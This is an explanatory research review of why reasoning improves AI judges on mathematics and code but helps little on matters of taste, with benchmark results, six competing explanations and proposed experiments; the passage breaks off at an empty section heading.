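# What partly checkable evaluation tasks show about why reasoning helps AI judges

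## Reasoning judges and the result to be explained

A language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to an instruction, and its developers constantly need to know how good that text is. Human graders are slow and expensive, so since about 2023 developers have passed much of the grading to other language models, a practice researchers call LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). In an early study of the practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that it was scalable but prone to errors. Most judges favoured whichever response came first, padding could win a response a better verdict, and judges made mistakes on mathematics questions.

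Newer models can reason at length before they answer. This makes them much better judges of mathematics and code, but often helps little when they judge writing or creativity. The reason for this difference matters in practice because reasoning can make a verdict several times more expensive, and developers want to know which verdicts they can trust.

### What a judge does, and how researchers grade it

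A judge may score a single response, for example from 1 to 10. It may choose the better of two responses to the same instruction, as in most of the benchmarks below. Or it may decide, yes or no, whether a response meets a single requirement, called a *criterion*, such as "has exactly two sentences" or "is polite."

A *reasoning judge* writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. As it writes, it can redo a calculation, go through the two responses line by line, or reverse an earlier opinion. A *direct judge* gives its verdict at once or after a short explanation. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family, work in either mode, so a researcher can run the same model on the same items with reasoning on and then off. The two runs form a *matched pair*. Comparing two unrelated models is much less informative because they also differ in size, training data and much else.

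To grade the judge, researchers need a label for each item, meaning a record of the verdict they take to be right. Judge accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label, and on pairs of responses a coin flip scores 50%. The *reasoning gain* is then a subtraction:

reasoning gain = accuracy of the reasoning judge − accuracy of the direct judge, on the same items

If a direct judge gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right and the same model with reasoning gets 780, the gain is 8 percentage points. When the judge gives scores instead of choices, researchers usually report how closely its scores track human scores.

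The label for a mathematics problem may come from the known answer, and the label for a program may come from running it, while the label for a poem comes from asking people.

### Two kinds of criterion in one instruction

One real instruction shows the difference. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, reproduce a request for a "high converting" Facebook advertising headline for a house, with the city given as Seattle and the price as 500000. Whether a headline names Seattle and states the price is a *checkable criterion*: a fixed procedure or available evidence can settle it, and here a text search would do. Whether the headline would make people want the house is an *uncheckable criterion*, one that only people's judgment settles and on which competent people may differ. (An advertiser could run two headlines and count the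 sales. A judge that has only the text cannot.)

Both responses in the example name the city and the price, so searching for "Seattle" and "500,000" doesn't distinguish them. A judge must choose between them on qualities that are harder to check. One is a curt "Seattle Home for Sale" with the price and a call to act fast, while the other adds a preamble and a line about modern luxury. The human raters scored the curt one higher overall and the longer one higher on helpfulness.

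Such disagreement can be large. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared each pair of short stories, one by a model with reasoning and one by a model without it. The readers' preferences varied, and 55.2% of all votes went to the reasoning model's story. A panel of model judges picked that story in 98.3% of pairs. When readers split four to three on a pair, it is hard to say which verdict would be correct, and harder still to call the judges' near-uniform preference accurate.

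An evaluation task that contains both kinds of criterion, as the house advertisement does, is a *partly checkable task*.

### Where reasoning helps a judge

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the contrast most clearly. It tests matched pairs of Qwen3 models at three sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) on three benchmarks of labelled response pairs. JudgeBench draws on programming contests, mathematics competitions, reasoning problems and college-level multiple-choice questions. RewardBench covers mathematics, code, general chat and safety, where safety means refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. RewardBench 2 adds factual accuracy and precise instruction following.

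Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and coding, while those on safety and knowledge were small and in places negative. Both judges used the same sampling settings and almost identical prompts, except that the direct judge was asked for a short explanation and the reasoning judge for an explanation. The results therefore measure the gain from long reasoning over a few sentences of explanation, and a judge that gave no explanation might have done worse than the direct judge.

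Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and sorted them into recurring patterns. Reasoning helped when the verdict required a check. One JudgeBench problem depended on Legendre's formula, which counts how many times a prime number divides a factorial. The direct judge preferred the response with the fuller explanations, although that response undercounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge calculated ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8 (the brackets mean rounding down), found the error, and chose the other response.

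Reasoning did not help when the right choice was plain from the text. For example, two responses explained why Mars looks red, one by iron oxide and the other by copper oxide. The judge easily picked the iron oxide response both with and without reasoning, so reasoning brought no gain even though the criterion was clearly checkable.

Reasoning also made some judgments worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the judge widening the evaluation and bringing in irrelevant considerations. Their example is a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The direct judge chose the response that settled on option D, which matched the label. The reasoning judge complained that this response had not fully explained why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, decided that the answer should be option I, and chose the other response. The excerpt does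 contain irrelevant considerations, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the judge answered the question itself, got it wrong, and marked both responses against its own wrong answer. The direct judge's success was not very impressive either, since it had described D, G and I as all correct and relied on the amount of detail.

The pattern is similar but less consistent across different models. Huang and colleagues compared four reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives and found the largest improvements in code and mathematics. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on knowledge, with a JudgeBench accuracy of 80.5% compared with 84.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to R1's training, which they think makes it more likely to invent facts. The models in each pair share a base model or a series but have different final weights, so some of the difference between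 them may not come from reasoning.

### What direct judges gain from other kinds of help

A reasoning judge might beat a direct one because of the extra computation or because of some information that the reasoning produces. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, because they also gave direct judges several substitutes for reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench and showed every pair of responses in both orders, so that a habit of favouring the first response could not inflate a judge's score. RewardBench's "Reasoning" category consists of mathematics and code. Accuracies in per cent, with reasoning off and then on, were as follows.

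| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Pooling several verdicts from the 4B direct judge tripled the computation but added less than 2 points in every category, whereas reasoning used 1.5 to 2.5 times the baseline computation. The benefit of reasoning therefore probably depends on how the model uses the extra computation, not only on the amount.

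Reference answers helped more. Jayarao and colleagues showed the judge one good answer, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 4B direct judge rose from 77.1% to 85.7% on Reasoning and from 60.1% to 70.3% on Chat Hard. These gains are roughly half of those from reasoning in each category. Perhaps much of what a reasoning judge produces is its own answer to compare against. A model-written reference can be wrong, however, and a better one might have closed more of the gap.

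Direct judges clearly beat reasoning judges only on safety, when they were given a rubric, a written checklist of what a good response must do. The 4B direct judge reached 95.3% accuracy with a rubric, against 87.7% with reasoning, and the 1.7B judge reached 84.5% against 71.7%. At 0.6B the rubric lowered accuracy slightly. The safety rubrics define a proper refusal and penalise both hedging and refusing harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues argue that safety verdicts depend on a policy. If so, a model that does not know the policy cannot work it out by thinking longer. On the Reasoning category, the rubric changed the 4B judge's accuracy by only 1.5 points.

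A gain is also a net figure: the errors that reasoning corrects minus those it introduces. On Chat Hard, reasoning corrected 22.5% of items that the direct judge had got wrong and introduced errors on 4.0% that it had got right. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so they nearly cancelled out.

### Judges of taste

None of these benchmarks has a category that tests only taste. Chat comes closest. Chat Hard is a doubtful substitute because much of it tests whether a judge notices that an attractive response has departed from the instruction.

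The cleanest comparison is in *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), where models rated the creativity of images with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not meaningfully improve agreement with human ratings. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges on tasks that combine images and text, found larger gains on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended generation, although small models improved on both and large models improved little on either.

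*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports less encouraging results. General-purpose judges averaged 53.9% accuracy on pairs of creative texts, barely better than guessing, and a model's reasoning ability was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy (r = 0.08). The correlation is across different models, not matched pairs with and without reasoning, so it is weak evidence about reasoning itself. The best performer on the English texts, at 81.8%, was RM-R1, a small model that reasons before it scores and was trained specifically for judging. That result suggests reasoning is not useless for taste in principle.

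In *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Tie, Luo and colleagues tested 19 models as judges on six datasets they had built with human-annotated reference verdicts. They class three of the datasets as reasoning-intensive (mathematics, logic, code) and three as not (knowledge, roleplay, writing). Some judges were better on the structured tasks, and others were more efficient or better suited to writing and roleplay. A judge's written reasoning did not reliably indicate whether its verdict was right, and the mismatches were systematic and depended on difficulty. Their remedy, like that of Zhang and colleagues, is a router, a program that sends each item to a suitable judge and can work well even if no one knows why one judge suits mathematics and another suits fiction.

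### Why comparing mathematics with taste cannot identify the cause

At least six explanations fit the contrast. The judge may be solving the problem itself, carrying out long checks, attending to each criterion in turn, or repeating what it practised in training. The contrast may instead come from unreliable labels or from how weak the direct judge was. Any of these explanations would lead us to expect a large gain on algebra and a small one on poetry, because algebra and poetry differ in so many ways.

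The effect of difficulty is the easiest to see in the figures. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B direct judge was already right on 95.1% of ordinary chat, so no method could have added more than 4.9 points. The 0.6B judge started from 64.0% on the same items and gained 19.1 points from reasoning, slightly more than it gained on mathematics and code. On the same subject, then, the gain went from negligible to very large as the direct judge got weaker. But starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains. At 4B, reasoning removed about 83% of the direct judge's errors on mathematics and code but only 47% on Chat Hard, where there were more errors to remove.

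Label quality also varies by subject. A competition problem has one answer, while a label on a story records what a few readers liked, and errors in labels can hide a real gain from reasoning. Label quality varies even within a single task. In *Beyond One Path* (2026), people and a model judge scored the same attempts at interactive tasks and agreed less on originality than on how well grounded or how elaborate an attempt was.

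Zhang and colleagues point out that developers of the leading open models typically teach reasoning through problems with verifiable answers and do not train directly for judging. Mathematics and code are the standard examples. A judge may do well on these problems because they need step-by-step checking, or simply because it was trained on thousands like them. RM-R1's success on creative writing makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

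The subject itself is a bundle. Mathematics usually offers a solution to find, a sequence of steps to verify and a fact of the matter, and taste usually offers none of these. Knowledge questions pull the bundle apart a little: the ones in JudgeBench have a right answer, yet they gained about as little as safety did. Whatever separates the tasks where reasoning pays from those where it does not, it cannot be checkability alone. Mathematics is not uniform either. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning raised the agreement of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with the reference grades from 0.72 to 0.84, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.84 after a fourfold increase. (Gemini was reasoning at its default setting too, so the second comparison is between some reasoning and a lot.)

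Adding more subjects to the comparison would not help much, since each would differ in difficulty, labels and training. A better design keeps the text fixed and varies the criterion. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for judging AI agents that operate a computer, suggests that this can reveal differences that an average over the whole benchmark would hide. More reasoning effort improved recent judges on most of its measures, but it generally made two of OpenAI's models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because they overestimated what was possible.

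The Seattle headline allows the same comparison between a checkable criterion and an uncheckable one. The same judge can decide, with reasoning on and off, whether the headline states the price and whether it is appealing. Both questions are about the same text, so the topic, writer and length are identical. The questions can still differ in difficulty, label quality and resemblance to the judge's training. A researcher can measure difficulty and label quality for each criterion, and can look for checkable criteria that resemble nothing in the training.

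## Six explanations and what each predicts

Four of the six explanations describe something that long reasoning does for a judge, and the other two put the contrast down to measurement.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

According to the *own-solution explanation*, the judge works out its own answer and spots wrong responses by comparing them with it. This fits the contrast between competition problems and poems well, since only the problems have an answer to find.

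If judges work this way, they should judge best on problems they can solve. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *JudgeBench*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each hard question several times and kept a question only if some answers were right and others wrong. This gave 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if they contradicted themselves. The same models then answered the questions from scratch.

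Overall, solving and judging accuracy were similar. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. But the two scores differed within subjects. All four models tested were better at solving coding problems than at judging them (Claude solved 88.1% and judged 64.3%) and better at judging mathematics than at solving it (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% and judged 64.3%). The two scores are not quite comparable, because a judge that guessed independently each time would score about 25% under the two-order rule.

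The coding result may not count against the own-solution explanation, because programs are harder to compare than numbers: two correct programs can look completely different. Tan and colleagues also tried two prompts on GPT-4o. One asked only for a verdict, and the other told the judge to write its own answer first and then analyse both responses. The second prompt raised accuracy by 9 points in mathematics and lowered it by 2 in coding, as we would expect if writing its own answer helps a judge mainly when answers are easy to compare.

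A larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), found the same link between solving and judging. It tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as verifiers. As a verifier, each model read a problem with one proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning, and judged whether the answer was correct. Models that solved more problems were usually more accurate verifiers, and tasks that were easy to solve were usually easy to verify.

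The verifiers' errors are more informative. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. A judge that compares answers with its own would do this, because it would count a shared mistake as a match. But a judge that only follows the response's argument might also find a familiar mistake convincing. The study shows which verifiers do well, but not how much reasoning contributed, because every verifier reasoned.

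*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that judges do *not* usually work this way. Eleven models judged answers by three generally weaker models. Most of the judges leaned towards saying "correct," and they scored well wherever the answer they were judging was correct, whether or not they could solve the question themselves. The gap between their scores on questions they could and couldn't solve is therefore weaker support for the own-solution explanation than it first appears. On MMLU Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on questions it had itself answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

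Lin and colleagues therefore held the correctness of the judged answer fixed. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge can solve it, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it judges is right. The partial correlation between solving and judging is

r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. Across eleven judges and three datasets, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

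A weak correlation alone would prove little, because a judge whose own answer is wrong can still correctly reject a response that is wrong in a different way. But when the judge received its own earlier answer as a reference, 22 of the 33 values rose above 0.5, and the average increase was about 0.35. So without the reference, the judges probably weren't comparing responses with their own answers much. They were writing ordinary step-by-step explanations, though, and a model that reasons at length may more often solve the problem itself without being told to.

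More direct evidence against the own-solution explanation would be a reasoning gain that is as large on problems the judge cannot solve as on those it can, or a large gain on a criterion that gives the judge nothing to solve.

### Carrying out a long check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To check a completed Sudoku, a judge looks for repeated digits in each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. It doesn't have to solve the puzzle, but it has to keep track of 27 small checks. The *step-execution explanation* is that written reasoning lets a model do this by recording each result before moving on, whereas a direct judge, which writes no reasoning, must reach its verdict almost at once.

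This would explain how models could judge mathematics they could not solve. It also fits the differences between tasks that Lu and colleagues report. They measured how much a verifier improves a solver by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than on tests of knowledge. They point out that a model needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as to supply it.

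The pattern predates reasoning judges. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which found that writing out reasoning helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and has little effect or does some harm on knowledge and common-sense tasks. Judges may show the same pattern simply because they are language models. But mathematical tasks require both carrying out steps and finding an answer, so the meta-analysis cannot distinguish the step-execution explanation from the own-solution explanation.

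Only the step-execution explanation predicts that the gain from reasoning should grow with the number of steps in a check. A judge should gain more on "under 400 words" than on "under 10 words," provided that the response is close enough to the limit to need counting. If the gain stayed flat as the checks got longer, that would be evidence against the explanation.

### Keeping to the criterion

A grader who likes an essay tends to mark everything about it generously, including the spelling. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The *criterion-focus explanation* is that direct judges show the same effect, and that reasoning helps by making the judge restate each criterion and look for evidence about that criterion alone.

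AI judges do seem to show a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges giving similar scores on different dimensions when they receive several criteria together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a related effect, in which the verdict on one requirement changes with the other requirements in the list, even though the response stays the same. It is much less clear how the size of the halo compares with that in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve essay-scoring models as the correlation between scores on different traits after statistically adjusting for the essay's overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. But for the same human raters, it ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so comparisons across studies mean little.

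None of this shows that reasoning reduces the halo, and *Multi-Crit* gives some reason to doubt that it does. It asked judges about one criterion at a time, on pairs where people often preferred one response for, say, clarity and the other for accuracy. On open-ended prompts with such a conflict, the best judge reproduced a split verdict in only 66.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 66.0%, ahead of the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 at 62.6%. Three models with extra reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became less sensitive to such conflicts when they judged reasoning. This may be because their training rewarded overall accuracy, which gives a model no practice at separating criteria.

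Attention to criteria may also have limits. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes the American judge Hutcheson, who argued in 1929 that judges in court decide by hunch and that the reasoning appears only in the written opinion. If readers also form their preferences partly by hunch, a careful review of the stated criteria will miss some of what they liked.

On this view, reasoning should help most when the criterion and the judge's general impression conflict, as with a rude but otherwise excellent reply. If reasoning didn't help a judge in those cases, that would be strong evidence against this view.

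### Using a skill practised in training

According to the *training-match explanation*, reasoning is a learned skill that works best on material similar to what the judge trained on. A judge that learned to reason on mathematics and code may gain little from reasoning about poetry because its training contained no reasoning about poems, rather than because poetry is unsuited to reasoning.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, tested what happens when you train a model specifically for judging. They trained two judges from Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, using judgments labelled by GPT-4. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and gives its scores before a short explanation. The other, JudgeLRM, was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own reasoning and receives a reward when its scores agree with the labels.

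They also had each of the 702 test items rated from 1 to 10 for how much reasoning the judgment requires. Only about a fifth were rated 5 or higher, the cutoff for counting an item as demanding. The table shows the F1 scores against human labels.

| Category | Items demanding reasoning | Original model | Fine-tuned judge | JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |
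| Everyday life | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Office work | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

JudgeLRM's lead over the fine-tuned judge rises with the share of items that demand reasoning, from nothing on office work to 4.5 points on entertainment. Chen and colleagues conclude that judging is inherently reasoning-intensive. But JudgeLRM improved on the original model by 15 points on office work and only 10 on entertainment. Practice at judging apparently produced most of the gain on office work, which demanded the least reasoning, and reasoning added to the gain in other categories.

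The large gains on office tasks support the training-match explanation, because they show that judging improves a great deal when a model has been trained to do it. But the two trained judges learned from the same examples. If the match with training were all that mattered, reasoning should have given JudgeLRM a similar advantage in every category, and it did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are five categories and the judges differ in training method as well as in reasoning.

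The ratings of reasoning demand are also unreliable. They seem to reflect how complex a judgment sounds more than how many steps it takes. One item, which asks whether x = 2 or x = 0 solves x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, received a 3, with the comment that the check is straightforward and x = 2 is correct. But x = 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4. A comparison of two sets of notes on American history, one of them mostly repetition, received a 7.

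A large gain on a checkable criterion unlike anything in the model's training would count against the training-match explanation. This is hard to test because few developers publish enough about their training data to show which criteria are unlike it.

### Labels and room to improve

According to the *noisy-label explanation*, reasoning helps about equally everywhere, but poor labels hide the gain on matters of taste. When a label is wrong, a correct verdict loses credit and a mistaken one receives it, so a better judge's measured lead shrinks. In *Multi-Crit*, the best accuracy any proprietary model reached on a criterion tended to be higher when human annotators agreed more on that criterion (r = 0.73 across nine criteria). Noisy labels would produce this correlation, but the benchmark had already dropped items on which annotators clearly disagreed, so some of it probably reflects criteria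 that are hard for people and models alike.

We can test this explanation on items where many careful readers agree. If reasoning still doesn't improve judgments of tone on those items, noise in the labels was not hiding a gain.

According to the *room-to-improve explanation*, the gain depends on how often the direct judge was wrong, regardless of the kind of criterion. Zhang and colleagues support this by observing that larger models, which already judge well directly, have less to gain from choosing between the two modes. It explains part of the data, such as the small gains of good judges on ordinary chat.

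The rule that weak judges gain most does not fully explain, though, the results that Tan and colleagues published for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable effort. At low effort, it scored 83.3% on coding and 83.9% on mathematics, so it had almost the same room to improve in both. At high effort, it reached 100% on coding but only 87.5% on mathematics. On knowledge, where it had the most room to improve, its score rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%. The coding and mathematics gains amount to just seven and two more correct pairs, and low effort still involves reasoning. Even so, the knowledge result is hard to reconcile with the rule.

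Room to improve is better seen as a limit on the gain from reasoning than as a cause of it. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had room to improve, but extra reasoning changed only ten of its 200 decisions, and the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out.

### Predictions for six criteria

Suppose a researcher measures the reasoning gain on six criteria: a word limit, a required tone, a factual claim the judge must assess from memory, the same claim with a relevant document attached, whether a program works, and whether the program is easy to read. The table gives the gain each explanation predicts. In the noisy-label row, "full" means the gain that all criteria share under this explanation. The row also assumes that facts, counts and programs have reliable labels.

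| Explanation | Word count | Tone | Claim without evidence | Same claim with evidence | Code correctness | Code readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-solution | Little | Little | Little | Some | Large | Little |
| Step-execution | Large | Little | Little | Some, more if the evidence is scattered | Large | Little |
| Criterion-focus | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Training-match | Little, unless training included length limits | Little | Little | Some, if training included reading tasks | Large | Little |
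| Noisy-label | Full | Reduced | Full | Full | Full | Reduced |
| Room-to-improve | Large if the direct judge miscounts | Depends on direct accuracy | Large | Smaller | Depends on direct accuracy | Depends on direct accuracy |

Checking a word count separates the own-solution explanation from the step-execution explanation. The own-solution explanation is about solving the task that the writer faced. A judge that writes its own 100-word product description learns nothing about the length of someone else's. To find that length, it has to count the words, which takes about 100 steps. The count is an answer that the judge works out and compares with the limit, but it isn't a solution to the writer's task, so the own-solution explanation doesn't cover it.

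The two columns on factual claims are the most useful. For example, a judge that never learned a certain village library's opening date cannot work out by reasoning whether the library opened in 1931. Reasoning might improve the model's recall a little, but own-solution and step-execution both predict little gain. Room-to-improve predicts a large gain, because a direct judge that can only guess is wrong about half the time and so has plenty of room to improve.

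Adding the village's history to the prompt gives the judge a document to check the claim against. The own-solution and step-execution explanations therefore predict that the gain from reasoning will rise. The room-to-improve explanation predicts that it will fall, because the direct judge can also read the document and makes fewer errors. The noisy-label explanation predicts no change, because the document changes neither the claim's truth nor its label.

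Code correctness is much less informative, although reasoning judges do best on it. It has a solution to find, takes many steps to check, comes with reliable labels from running the program, and closely resembles the tasks models are trained on. Almost every explanation predicts a large gain, so finding one barely helps us choose between them. Code correctness is more useful when compared with readability on the same program. A clear gain on readability would favour criterion-focus, or room-to-improve if the direct judge was poor at assessing readability. The absence of a gain would fit own-solution, step-execution, training-match and, if the labels were bad enough, noisy labels.

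Some pairs of explanations can make the same predictions in every column. The predictions of own-solution and training-match don't reliably differ, because the problems that have answers to find are also the ones developers train on. Step-execution and training-match differ on the word count, but only for a model that has not been trained on length limits. If the direct judge is equally weak on all the criteria it can judge, criterion-focus and room-to-improve both predict gains on all of them.

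More than one explanation can be true. Reasoning could help with a word limit because the judge counts, and with code because the judge has seen thousands of similar programs, while poor labels hide a small real gain on tone. One explanation may also underlie another, since training on mathematics may be how a model learns to carry out long checks. The sensible aim is to find out how much of a gain disappears when one mechanism can no longer contribute.

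### Four further manipulations

*Supplying a reference answer* removes the judge's need to solve the problem. If the own-solution explanation is right, a correct reference should shrink the gain from reasoning on mathematics but not on word counts. Jayarao and colleagues gave reference answers to a direct judge and recovered about half of the gain from reasoning, which fits this explanation. But references also help on tasks where there is nothing to solve. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that they raised the average agreement between eleven judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, perhaps because a good example shows what standard to apply. An improvement from a reference is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps judges by letting them solve the problem.

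A false reference would be a sharper test. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had models mark students' physics answers with no reference solution, with a correct one and with a deliberately wrong one. Every model was less accurate with the wrong solution than with none, and some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from it. *Curse of Knowledge* also describes judges fixating on references, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges mark down correct answers that the reference leaves out. A judge that has worked out its own answer has grounds to distrust a false reference, so own-solution predicts that reasoning will protect a judge only on problems it can solve. Training-match gives no reason to expect that difference within a single subject.

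*Supplying a tool* does the same for step-execution. If the prompt includes a word counter or a set of test results, the direct judge no longer has to carry out the steps, and most of the gain from reasoning should vanish. This works best where a single output settles the question. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied how misleading hints affect judges that can use tools. It suggests that a narrow executable check leaves less room for bias than evidence scattered over files and databases, where the judge still has to choose what to inspect and how to weigh it. So even if the step-execution explanation is correct, a judge with tools may still need reasoning when the evidence is scattered.

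Asking about one criterion at a time removes much of the competition for the judge's attention, so the criterion-focus explanation predicts that reasoning will help more when the judge has the whole list. A small gain when criteria are judged separately is compatible with this explanation, but an equal gain in both arrangements would contradict it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had judges either give a verdict on each criterion separately or read the whole list first, and repeated the separate judgments at high reasoning effort. A test of criterion-focus needs all four combinations of arrangement and effort.

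Each of these three manipulations can make the direct judge more accurate, which leaves fewer errors for reasoning to remove. If the gain from reasoning falls from 10 points to 5 after the judge receives a word counter, that may be the only cause. It therefore helps to measure the share of the direct judge's errors that reasoning removes. If reasoning removes half of them both with and without the word counter, the tool left fewer errors to remove but did not replace the reasoning.

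*Changing the judge's training* is the most expensive manipulation and the only one that tests training-match directly. A researcher could train one copy of a model to reason about whether programs work and another copy to reason about whether they are readable, using the same number of examples for each. The researcher would then measure how much reasoning helps each copy judge each criterion. Training-match predicts that each copy will gain more on the criterion it was trained on. If own-solution or step-execution is right, both copies should gain more on correctness.

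## How to split a task and measure the gain on each part

The predictions above concern gains on separate criteria, but most benchmarks report a single gain for a whole task. To measure the separate gains, a researcher breaks the task into criteria, sorts and labels them, runs a matched pair on each, and compares the results. A mistake at an early step can make the gains on checkable and uncheckable criteria look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference.

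### Breaking the task into single criteria

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e." It splits the instruction into three criteria: the text has exactly two sentences, it avoids "e," and it is grammatical with valid words. The example response meets the first and third criteria but fails the second because it ends with "a lone tree."

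*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, aims for criteria that are clear and measurable, test one thing each, and don't depend on one another. The grammar criterion above doesn't fully follow these rules, since a grammatical sentence can contain an invented word. When a criterion has two parts, annotators tend to disagree or to answer "partly met," because they weigh the parts differently.

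Dependence between criteria is easier to miss. Another item in the same benchmark asks for a video game's age rating, with an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response is just "R-rated." Annotators marked the explanation as missing and also failed the response on the explanation's length and tone. A judge can get all three right just by noticing that the explanation is missing, without counting characters or assessing tone. Criteria that almost always fail together may depend on each other in this way. The simplest remedy is to mark a criterion "not applicable" when the thing it describes is absent.

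A split can also leave out criteria, and *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its checklist. Uncheckable criteria are probably more likely to be missing, because "under 100 words" is much easier to write down than what makes a joke work. If people consistently prefer one of two responses that meet all the same criteria, the checklist is incomplete.

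### Sorting the criteria before seeing any results

The next step is to sort the criteria by what would settle them.

| What settles it | Example | What a judge without tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The text avoids the letter "e" | Check the text letter by letter |
| Supplied evidence | The summary agrees with the attached article | Compare the two texts |
| Outside evidence | The village library opened in 1931 | Rely on memory |
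| Judgment only | The tone is friendly | Form an opinion |

Any judge that can read the prompt can check the first two groups, and no judge can check the last. Researchers should report outside evidence separately, because a judge needs a search tool to consult it. A code tool makes the first group almost trivial to check. "Checkable" is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the judge's tools as well as the criterion. Researchers should record how the label was settled and what the judge had available.

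Some criteria fall between groups no matter which tools are available. A grammar checker settles most grammar questions, but careful writers disagree about the rest. Even a requirement like "exactly two sentences" becomes arguable when a response contains a semicolon or a bulleted list.

Benchmarks' own categories don't reliably separate checkable criteria from uncheckable ones. Lee and colleagues separate faithfulness to a supplied text from factual accuracy in general, which matches two rows of the table. But *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts "every sentence uses the future tense" under style, although a competent reader could check it sentence by sentence. A researcher who treated its style category as uncheckable would therefore include some checkable criteria.

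The sorting has to happen before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them can move a doubtful criterion to whichever group suits the theory. It's better to have two people sort the criteria independently and to put the ones they disagree about in a separate group. If the conclusion depends on where those criteria go, it reflects the sorting rather than the effect of reasoning.

Each response should also supply criteria of both kinds, or the comparison will once again be between two subjects.

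### Labelling each criterion

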